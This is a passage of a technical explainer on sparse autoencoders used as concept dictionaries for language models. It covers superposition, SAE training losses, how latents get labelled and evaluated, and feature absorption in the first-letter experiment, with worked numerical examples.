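# Sparse autoencoders as concept dictionaries: where their features fall short and how this shows in use

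## What a sparse autoencoder is and what a concept dictionary would have to do

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions from a long list that it has learned. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a network produces its output by breaking the network into parts a person can understand. Around 2023, many people in that field hoped that each direction would stand for one concept, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. The list would then work as a dictionary. A user could look up the active entries to see what the network represents at a given moment, and could change an entry to change what the network does. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and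 colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that their conclusions about how useful SAEs are still differ.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. These numbers form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each token has one such vector that runs from input to output, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. Many SAEs rebuild the residual stream at a single layer, while others rebuild the activations of neurons inside a layer.

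In language models, single neurons mostly don't correspond to single concepts, though some neurons in image-recognition networks do, such as those that respond to curves and little else. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a very small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic. There is even less reason to expect a concept at each coordinate of the residual stream, because nothing in the architecture makes individual coordinates special. One could rotate the space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have the same model with entirely different coordinates.

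The superposition hypothesis, which later studies of single neurons have challenged, offers an explanation. It starts from the assumption that a network represents each of its variables as a direction in activation space, so that a stronger presence of the variable moves the activation further along that direction. These variables are the network's features. The hypothesis adds that there are more features than dimensions. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, an activation x with n numbers is a sum

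x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where each f is a feature direction, m is much larger than n, and almost all the coefficients a are zero for any one token.

The number of features, m, can exceed the number of dimensions, n, if the features' directions only have to be nearly at right angles. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions exactly at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. When two directions overlap a little, activity in one looks like faint activity in the other. Features that are rarely active rarely interfere in this way, so the network can tolerate the noise. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), who worked at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard, showed this in a small network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features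 were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, spread out as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues added that it was very unclear how far the result carries over to real networks.

Recovering the features is harder than storing them. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features. A nonlinear step, such as the one in an SAE, does better because it can cut off the small values that interference produces.

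A feature is a variable that the studied network itself represents. A latent is a unit that the SAE has learned. A concept is a property that a person can name and label, such as "mentions a living room". The literature tends to use "feature" for all three. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses the word for the network's meaningful concepts on one page and for the SAE's units on the next. This makes it easy to assume that latents, features and concepts correspond one to one, which would have to be demonstrated.

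### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns the activation x into a row of m latent values z, and the decoder turns those values back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

z = ReLU(W x + c)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

W is a table of learned weights with one row per latent, c and b are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent has an encoder row, which determines when and how strongly it fires, and a decoder direction d, which the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value. The decoder directions together are the dictionary. Whoever trains the SAE chooses the number of directions, called the width, which is usually many times the number of dimensions.

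Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared distance penalises bad reconstruction. The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the sum of the latent values, and the number λ sets its weight relative to the first term. The goal is a small L0, the average number of latents active on one token. But *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, explains that a count of active latents has no usable gradient, so training uses the sum of their values instead. Training also has to control the length of the decoder directions, because otherwise tiny latent values paired with very long directions would keep the penalty small.

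A small example with invented numbers makes this concrete. Let the activation have two dimensions and the SAE three latents. The latent for legal text has the decoder direction (1, 0), the latent for French has (0.6, 0.8), and the latent for computer code has (−0.8, −0.6). The model reads a French court ruling, and the activation is (2.6, 0.8). Suppose the encoder rows are (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (−0.8, −0.6), with all offsets at zero. Multiplying each row with the activation gives 2, 1 and −2.56, and ReLU turns the last value into 0. The decoder then computes

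2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

and two latents have rebuilt the activation exactly. The encoder row for legal text differs from its decoder direction because it has to cancel the part of the activation that comes from French. This is a reason to read a latent's meaning off its decoder direction, as Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, recommend: the encoder detects, and a good detector also contains whatever it needs to ignore distractions.

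The exact reconstruction is, however, not what the loss favours. With λ = 0.32 it costs 0.32 × 3 = 0.96. If the two latents take the values 1.9 and 0.9 instead, the reconstruction is (2.44, 0.72), the squared error is 0.032, the penalty falls to 0.896, and the total is 0.928. So the SAE gains by understating both values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues treat this bias, called shrinkage, as a defect of the L1 penalty, and their Gated SAE uses separate computations for whether a latent is active and for how strong it is, with the penalty on the former alone. Other designs also change how the encoder enforces sparsity:

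- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves the L1 penalty to push most of the others there during training.
- TopK keeps the k largest latent values for each activation and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK applies the same budget to a whole batch of activations, so that some tokens get more latents than others.
- JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold, passes values above the threshold unchanged and sets the others to zero.

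Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 language models, uses JumpReLU. People usually judge these designs by both L0 and explained variance. Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. It is 1 when reconstruction is perfect and 0 when the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation.

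### How the hope arose

Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse dictionary learning in the 1990s to model how the brain might encode natural images. Two papers in the autumn of 2023 drew wide attention to its use on language models.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) took the idea of a concept dictionary most literally. They assumed that unknown "ground truth" features generate the activations, and they wanted a dictionary with an entry pointing in nearly the same direction as each of those features. They trained SAEs on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and scored the latents by auto-interpretation. In this method, a language model writes a description of a latent from examples of text that activate it, then uses the description to predict the latent's values on other text. The score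 is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. In the early layers the latents scored well above neurons, random directions and older decomposition methods, but by the last layer this advantage had almost disappeared. The scores were also not high in absolute terms, with the first five latents in one dictionary ranging from −0.11 to 0.57.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their best-known example is a latent for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. No neuron in the transformer came close to matching this latent. When they trained a second transformer from a different random start and fitted an SAE to it, they found a latent whose activity had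 a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first. They said they had picked examples that were easy to analyse.

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied SAEs to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Until then, it was uncertain whether the method would work on a large commercial model. Their three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. One latent fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and several other languages, and on pictures of it, though the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this latent's value at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Turning it up on correct code made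 the model output a false error message.

These cases are striking, and the interventions are stronger evidence than the lists of matching texts because the SAE's training never involved the model's output. But they are individual cases. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents did not fire in a sample of ten million tokens, and Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains.

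### What a dictionary would have to do

Calling such a list a dictionary of concepts commits one to four things:

1. A latent fires on all the cases of its concept and on no others.
2. The list does not depend on arbitrary training choices, such as the random starting weights or the width.
3. Acting on a latent changes its concept in the model's behaviour and nothing else.
4. A user can find concepts in the list that nobody specified beforehand.

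Bricken and colleagues set out to show most of this, in milder form, for each of their chosen latents: that the context is usually there when the latent fires, that the latent usually fires when the context is there, that it has fitting effects on the output, and that a similar latent turns up in another model. They put more weight on ruling out false firings than on catching every case, because their target was polysemanticity, and a unit that fires on some Arabic text and nothing else is still far cleaner than one that fires on both citations and Korean. Their Arabic latent did miss cases. In random examples it stayed at zero on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and each time a different Arabic latent fired there. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found a latent that fires almost only on apostrophes but not on all of them, with other latents for the apostrophes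 in "we'll" and "don't". Such gaps matter little to someone who wants proof that the network has a variable for Arabic, but they can cause a monitor that watches a single latent to miss a dangerous topic.

Clean control requires a precise definition of acting on a latent. The method of Templeton and colleagues, which Jørgensen and Hansen also use, first computes the reconstruction error e = x − x̂, then sets the chosen latent to a value α, runs the decoder and adds e back. This adds (α − z)d to the activation. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that leaving out the error changes both the latent and everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, so one cannot tell which change caused the new behaviour. Even a clean edit with the expected result does not show that the model normally uses that direction in the same way.

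The fourth demand sets SAEs apart from methods that start from labelled examples. Templeton and colleagues, for example, asked a model to "forget" a word, and it replied, falsely, that it had. Among the latents active just before the answer, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they turned it up, the model gave the word and replied that it could not forget. Someone starting from labelled examples would probably not have thought to build a detector for inner conflict for that prompt.

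None of the four demands appears in the loss. The loss contains no concept labels, so it cannot reward latents for matching concepts, and sometimes it is lower when they don't match. In the example of the French court ruling, a single latent pointing in the direction of (2.6, 0.8) would reconstruct the activation exactly with a value of about 2.72. The loss would then be 0.87, while separate latents for law and French achieve 0.928 at best. If French legal texts are common in the training data, the loss favours a latent for the combination, even where the network represents law and French separately. A related pressure produces feature absorption, in which a general latent does not fire on cases that a more specific latent covers.

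The loss does not compare one training run with another. Researchers have to choose the width and λ themselves, and Templeton and colleagues admit that it is not clear how to balance reconstruction against sparsity, or how to tell whether a balance is good. The standard loss also leaves out the model's later layers, so good control over the model is at best a by-product of training. Concepts that nobody foresaw enter the dictionary only as far as they help to reconstruct activations on average, which puts rare ones at a disadvantage. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger the dictionary has to be before the concept gets its own latent. They also report that dictionaries with low loss tended to have interpretable latents as long as λ was reasonable, which makes the loss a usable guide. Korznikov and colleagues have since cast doubt on the other common guides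 too, by showing that SAEs with parts frozen at random values score close to fully trained ones.

A dictionary can't be compared with the true list of a real model's features, because no such list exists. Researchers can build artificial data from directions they chose and check whether an SAE recovers them, but with a language model, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, they can only test their interpretation of each latent. Researchers also haven't settled what would belong on the list. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first, "any function of the input", includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car, and the second, "any property that humans understand", would leave out anything a network has discovered that people have not. They leaned towards the third, "any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", though they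 called it slightly circular, and nobody can check it by looking at the network being studied. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models consist of features at all or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They also looked for a single number that would tell them whether an SAE was working, but found none that satisfied them.

### Measuring against labels

Latents can still be tested on concepts for which people have labels. Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are cases of the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's cases on which the latent fires. If 100 texts in a collection mention a living room, and a latent fires on 80 texts, 60 of which mention one, its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.6. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67 and approaches zero if either does. Jørgensen and Hansen observe that a latent with high precision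 and low recall probably tracks a narrower category than its label, and one with low precision and high recall probably tracks a broader one. Recall is harder to establish without a labelled collection. Templeton and colleagues could have a language model judge whether the texts that activate a latent fit its description, but they knew of no unbiased way to produce texts about a concept and see how many the latent misses.

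The standard alternative to an SAE is the linear probe. It learns one weight per dimension from labeled activations and computes a weighted sum that should be high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. An SAE's encoder row has the same form, so Jørgensen and Hansen view an SAE as a large set of linear probes without known labels. This makes the probe a fair baseline for detection, because it shows how much a linear readout can get from the same activations when it has labels.

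Probes and latents both produce scores, and turning a score into a yes or no requires a threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate cases from non-cases without requiring one. It is the chance that a random case of the concept scores higher than a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It doesn't reflect how rare the concept is. A detector that catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of everything else has a respectable AUROC, but if only one text in a thousand is a case, fewer than 2% of the texts it flags are cases.

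Templeton and colleagues made an early comparison of latents and probes. For a few concepts, they built simple probes from the same handful of examples they had used to pick out a latent, subtracting the activations for the negative examples from those for the positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them most. In most cases, adding the directions to the model's activations also failed to steer it as intended, even where the latent had worked. However, a handful of examples is little data for building a probe, and they left open whether the latents' advantage would matter in practice.

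## Testing whether a latent matches its label

Labels for latents usually come from auto-interpretation, the method that Cunningham and colleagues used and that OpenAI researchers had introduced for neurons in 2023. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out the version in SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs:

1. Run the studied model over a large body of text and record where the latent fires and how strongly.
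2. Cut out windows of 21 tokens: 12 around the latent's highest peaks, 7 from its other firings (with stronger ones more likely to be drawn), and 10 from random places.
3. Show a language model 15 of the windows, with the firing tokens marked, and ask it for a short description of when the latent fires.
4. Show a judge, also a language model, the description and the other 14 windows without marks, and ask it which of them make the latent fire.

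If the 15 windows in step 3 are all firing ones, the judge sees four firing windows and ten random ones. Other versions change the judge's task. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, distinguish simulation, detection and fuzzing. In simulation, the judge estimates the latent's value at each token. In detection, it decides whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it decides whether one highlighted token makes the latent fire. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) used detection with 100 firing and 100 non-firing sequences per latent.

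These scores measure how well a description predicts a latent's activations on the sampled text. Measuring the latent's precision and recall for the concept still requires labelled text, chosen regardless of whether the latent fires on it.

### Why the usual score hides misses

Suppose a concept occurs on 1 token in 1,000, and a latent fires on half of these tokens and nowhere else. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so it misses the concept on 1 token in 2,000. A random sample of 50 non-firing tokens will contain about 50 × 1/2,000 = 0.025 missed cases on average, and about 39 out of 40 such samples will contain none. If a tester adds 50 firing tokens and a perfect judge uses the correct description of the concept to predict where the latent fires, the judge will be wrong on an average of 0.025 of the 100 tokens. The average score will be 99.975%, compared with 100% for a latent that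 fires on every occurrence of the concept.

Drawing more random text doesn't fix this, because missed cases still make up only 1 in 2,000 tokens. SAEBench's ten random windows contain 210 tokens in total, which gives about 0.1 missed cases on average. The misses only show up in text that the tester chose because it contains the concept.

Testing on random text can also make a wrong label look right. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, together about 0.01% of tokens, with a label that mentions only Socrates. A random sample will probably contain neither, and a judge who always answers "does not fire" will then be right every time. Including examples on which the latent fires, as SAEBench does, can reveal that the label omits Los Angeles, but it doesn't help find cases where the latent should have fired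 and didn't.

Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found a miss of this kind in a latent for mentions of a living room. The latent did not fire on French text, which an English test set would not have revealed. Misses can also depend on what else is in the text. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found, in an experiment on artificial data, that some latents that fired for a feature on its own did not fire when the feature appeared with another. The effect was mild in the setting described in the paper as most realistic, which had 100 features.

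### Weak activations and labels of the wrong breadth

A label depends heavily on which firings the labelling model is shown. For the Arabic latent from Bricken and colleagues, the share of firings on Arabic text was much higher among strong firings than among all firings. Paulo and Belrose tested the effect of firing strength more generally, and without labels. They showed an evaluator five short texts and asked for the odd one out. A latent fired with similar strength on four of the texts and didn't fire on the fifth, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. For 56 latents from SAEs on a small model, SmolLM2 135M, human evaluators were right 65% of the time on average and 78% of the time on the strongest firings. Accuracy on the strongest tenth of firings was up to 20% higher than on the weakest tenth.

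Weak firings are harder to interpret, but they are not noise: accuracy on the weakest tenth was well above chance, and it stayed above 75% for the clearest latents. In a second version of the test, all five texts made the latent fire, but one came from a different range of strengths. The evaluator, the language model Llama 3.1 70B, picked out a text from the weakest tenth among four from the strongest in 51% of trials. If latents stood for simple yes-or-no concepts, strong and weak cases would look alike, and the evaluator would have to guess, which would succeed in about 20% of trials. A label based on strong firings may therefore describe only part of what a latent does, and a user who counts every non-zero value as a detection can expect lower precision than the label suggests.

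The choice of examples also affects how broad the label is. If a latent's strongest firings are all of one kind, a label based on them will name only that kind and be too narrow. To reduce this risk, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the labelling model examples from every range of firing strength, along with some text on which the latent doesn't fire.

A label can also be too shallow, when the labelling model describes a topic that the examples share instead of what triggers the latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent labelled as web development instructions on Neuronpedia, a public website of latents with machine-written labels. Texts written to fit this label did not activate the latent at all, because it responds to code in one programming language, Dart. Another latent was labelled "third-person singular verbs", but its trigger was the word "Hates"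 in film titles. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) found that a latent labelled "lasting, enduring, eternal states" repeatedly peaked on the word "forever". These cases were selected to show the advantages of each paper's own labelling method, so they don't show how common such errors are.

Surface cues are particularly easy to mistake for abstract concepts. A latent that fires on arguments may be responding to the reasoning or to the word "therefore". *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) separates the two with three sets of text: ordinary passages of reasoning mixed with unrelated text, passages that keep the reasoning but lack its usual cues, and passages that keep the cues but contain no reasoning. A latent for "therefore" would do well on the first set and fail on the other two. The usual auto-interpretation score corresponds roughly to testing on the first set alone. *SAGE* (2025) proposes having a language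 model write several candidate labels, test them on the SAE and revise them, instead of producing a single label in one pass.

### What an average over latents conceals

To rate a whole SAE, researchers usually average the scores of a random sample of its latents. Every latent then counts equally, whether it fires on one token in a million or on every fifth token. Smith and colleagues suggest also weighting each latent by how often it fires. If latent i has the score sᵢ and fires on a share pᵢ of tokens, the two averages for a dictionary of m latents are

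uniform average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m

frequency-weighted average = (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₘsₘ) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ)

The weighted average estimates how readable an active latent is likely to be when someone runs the model on ordinary text.

They construct an extreme case in which the uniform and weighted averages differ greatly. Of the SAE's m latents, m − n each fire on one particular bigram (a pair of adjacent tokens), and the remaining n alone reconstruct the activation, which has n dimensions. As an invented example, suppose n is 2,000, m is 100,000, every bigram latent scores 1, and every other latent scores 0. The uniform average is then 0.98. But at most one bigram latent fires at any token, so if all 2,000 other latents fire as well, the weighted average is at most 1/2,001, or about 0.0005. The uniform average is therefore nearly perfect even though this SAE would explain practically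 nothing about the model.

Real SAEs are much less extreme. Smith and colleagues trained several designs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. They found that, at every level of sparsity, latents tended to be less interpretable the more often they fired. The weighted averages mostly fell as L0 rose, while the uniform averages showed no clear pattern.

Zhang and Wang found a similar but small effect in more than 600 SAEs. They ranked latents by their average share of the total activation on an input and scored them with a stricter test. The judge sees three texts on which the latent's activation is low, medium and high, and must put them in the right order, which guessing would achieve one time in six. The top quarter of latents in this ranking scored 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. About a third of the SAEs showed no such gap, and the gap was not statistically significant for Gated SAEs or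 for JumpReLU SAEs, which Gemma Scope uses.

Rare latents hardly affect the weighted score, but they are the ones that matter to a user looking for a rare but dangerous topic. The score also depends on the text used to measure the frequencies. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages, and they leave open whether the frequent latents are meaningless or just not yet understood.

### Testing latents on new text

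In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured misses directly by testing a latent's sensitivity, the probability that it fires on new text similar to the text that already activates it. For each latent, they collected 15 texts that activate it, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts with the same properties, and counted how many activated the latent. The prompt contained the examples but no label, so a bad label could not cause a low result. In early trials, adding a machine-written label made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, which they attribute to overly general labels.

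They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 with an auto-interpretation score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or less of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or less. The correlation between the score and sensitivity was only 0.24. To check that the new texts were similar to the original examples, they had human raters compare the two without knowing which were which. The raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its firing examples, close to the 83% for real firing examples.

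So about 6% of the well-labelled latents miss at least half of the cases in this test. The test covers the easier latents. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 and kept 2,061, after removing those with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens and those that often stopped firing when the examples were shortened. The new texts also imitate the latent's known examples. If a latent for living rooms fires only on English, its examples will be in English, the new texts will probably be too, and the latent can reach a sensitivity of 1 while missing every mention of a living room in French. High sensitivity therefore shows that a latent fires reliably on texts similar to its known examples, but not that it has high recall for the concept in its label. Average sensitivity also fell as the SAEs got wider, from 0.92–0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with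 about a million.

Words with several meanings can be used to test for both kinds of error. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) took 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as with "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in one about a gap between teeth. For each pair, they checked whether the same latent was the most active on the word in both sentences. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top latent. Precision is the share of pairs with the same top latent in which the word has the same meaning.

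In GPT-2 small, plain ReLU SAEs reached the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although JumpReLU and TopK were designed to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. This ranking needs some caution, because an SAE can reach an F1 of 0.67 without distinguishing any meanings. This would happen if the top latent depended only on the word's spelling, which would give a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. Minegishi and colleagues advise looking at all the measures together, because an SAE that activates latents at random does extremely well at giving different meanings different latents. They also concede that the most active latent may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. They trained their SAEs mostly on sentences from the same collection as the test, so the ranking may not hold for SAEs trained on general text.

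### Starting from labelled data

One can also start with labels and look for latents that match them, rather than finding a label for each latent. Jørgensen and Hansen did this with posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a latent fires and counted the latent as present if this share exceeded a threshold τ. They then compared these decisions with the tags, trying values of τ from 0.05 to 0.95 and keeping the best.

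Ordinary F1 is a poor basis for comparing tags, because it depends on how common each tag is. Suppose a latent marks 60% of the posts with a tag and 1% of all the others. If 1,000 of 10,000 posts have the tag, that makes 600 hits, 400 misses and 90 false alarms, and F1 is 0.71. If only 100 posts have it, there are 60 hits, 40 misses and 99 false alarms, and F1 drops to 0.46, although the latent is just as good at telling the posts apart. Calibrated F1 removes this difference by adjusting the false alarms to what they would be if every tag were equally common:

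calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN), with w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of hits, false alarms and misses, π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a reference share used for all tags. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001. In the example, w is 111 for the common tag and about 10.1 for the rare one, and calibrated F1 is 0.10 for both. It is low because there would be many false alarms for each hit if only one post in a thousand had the tag.

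The selection was limited to tags with at least 50 posts and latents with a high score for influence on the output, and the 50 best tag-latent pairs were kept. Latents chosen this way also steered the model better than AxBench had reported for SAEs.

This procedure's main advantage over auto-interpretation is that it counts misses. However, it can only find concepts that are on the list of tags, and users don't tag everything their posts are about. It also favours latents for broad topics, because the lowest threshold is 5% of a post's tokens and a latent for a single word would rarely reach it. Trying many latents and thresholds on the same posts produces some good matches by chance, so a match needs to be confirmed on other posts.

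### A checklist for accepting a label

- State what the label covers, including languages, spellings and word forms, before looking at any scores.
- Choose the activation value that counts as firing, and read examples just above it as well as the strongest ones.
- Estimate precision from firings of all strengths, on text in which the concept is as rare as it will be in use.
- Estimate recall on cases collected without the latent's help, including other languages and unusual wordings.
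- Add near misses that have the concept's usual cues but not the concept.
- Repeat the measurement on data that played no part in choosing the latent, the label or the threshold.
- If the latent is meant for control, test its effect on the output separately. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual latents from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and found that few of them changed the output in a consistent direction.

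## Why latents miss cases: splitting, absorption and hedging

When a general latent misses a case, a more specific latent often fires instead, as happened with the general latents for Arabic and for apostrophes. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this pattern feature absorption and measured it on the first letter of a word, a concept for which every case has an undisputed label.

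### The first-letter experiment

The experiment gives Gemma 2 2B prompts that contain a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and end with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:", where the next token should be D. Every word is a single token made up of English letters. Gemma 2 2B does well at this, so the letter must be available somewhere in its activations. Chanin and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the word's position and trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on 80% of the tokens. They used the other 20% to test both the probes and the latents.

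The latents came from the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues picked the latent whose encoder row had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. One or two latents stood out clearly for each letter, and picking the latent that classified best gave nearly the same results.

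No SAE matched the probes. F1 varied widely between SAEs and depended heavily on L0. At low L0, the letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall, and at high L0 the reverse. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in later layers. But the best L0 also differed between letters, and for rare letters such as Z it was the lowest available, so these averages don't identify a setting that suits the whole dictionary.

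The probes predictably did better, since they were trained on labels and the SAEs were not. The SAEs' errors were more surprising, because a latent could activate on most words with S but not at all on a few that are no harder to spell.

### The missing S in "short"

In one layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on the token "short", although the probe classifies this token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, fires instead.

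The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction.

To test whether this affects the model's output, Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero and measured the change in the difference between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the 25 wrong ones. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while the effects of all other latents were well below 0.5. They then removed only the S direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, and the effect disappeared. Latent 1085, which represents "short", therefore carries the information that the word starts with S, and latent 6510, which represents an initial S,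 doesn't fire on that word. Someone who reads the texts on which latent 6510 fires most strongly has no reason to suspect this gap.

Missed cases could also affect attempts to control a model through its latents. Chanin and colleagues set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and turned on the latent for another letter. This worked best in layers 7 to 9 and with the narrower SAEs, but it changed the answer completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption would explain some of the failures, since setting a latent to zero does nothing if it is already zero.

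### How often absorption occurs

Chanin and colleagues counted such cases in four steps:

1. Find the latents for a letter with k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that may use only k latents. Start with one latent and add another as long as it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the ordinary probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. For each word, estimate how much every active latent contributes to the model's answer.
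4. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect is ahead of the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

Every SAE they tested showed absorption. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, differed a lot between letters and had no obvious trend across layers. The SAEs they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B also showed absorption. They regard the rate as an underestimate because it leaves out cases in which several latents share the letter direction or the letter latent fires weakly. The measurement also stops working after layer 17, because by about layer 18 the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, and removing something at the word's position then has little effect.

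These 2024 results come from a small model of that year, but later studies have found the same problem. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) ran SAEBench's version of the test on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 40 had an absorption rate of 0.49, so for about half of the words that the probe could classify, other latents represented the letter instead. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) measured absorption in SAEs for GPT-2 small, an even smaller and older model. None of these tests covers a model near the current frontier, and all of them use spelling.

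An example from Bussmann and colleagues suggests that latents for meanings can miss cases in the same way. They trained SAEs of several widths on a four-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on Lily or Sue, which each had their own latent. They picked this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such misses are.

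### How splitting differs from absorption

Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, in which several narrower latents divide up one concept. In a layer-0 SAE, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for words that start with L, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. Adding a second latent to a k-sparse probe raised its F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01.

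Splitting of this kind does little harm. Both latents have recognisable labels, the division between them makes sense, and a user who wants every L can combine them. For some purposes, the narrower latents are more useful. In absorption, the general latent still exists and seems intact, but its exceptions look arbitrary. Those exceptions belong to latents whose labels don't mention the concept, so someone looking for words that start with S would be unlikely to check a latent for "short".

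Splitting can still remove a useful general latent. In an example from Bussmann and colleagues, separate latents for commas, periods and question marks replace a single latent for punctuation marks. The model may well use the general concept, but the dictionary no longer has a latent for it, and its direction remains only as a part of each narrower latent. Absorption would have the same result if specific latents took over every case of the general one.

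### Why absorption lowers the loss

Let p be the direction of a general feature, the parent, and c the direction of a specific feature, the child. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. The child occurs only with the parent, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". Suppose the activation is p on 10% of tokens, p + c on 2%, and zero on the rest.

A clean SAE has one latent with p as its encoder row and decoder direction and another with c. It reconstructs everything exactly, with one active latent on 10% of tokens and two on 2%, so

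L0 = 0.10 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.14

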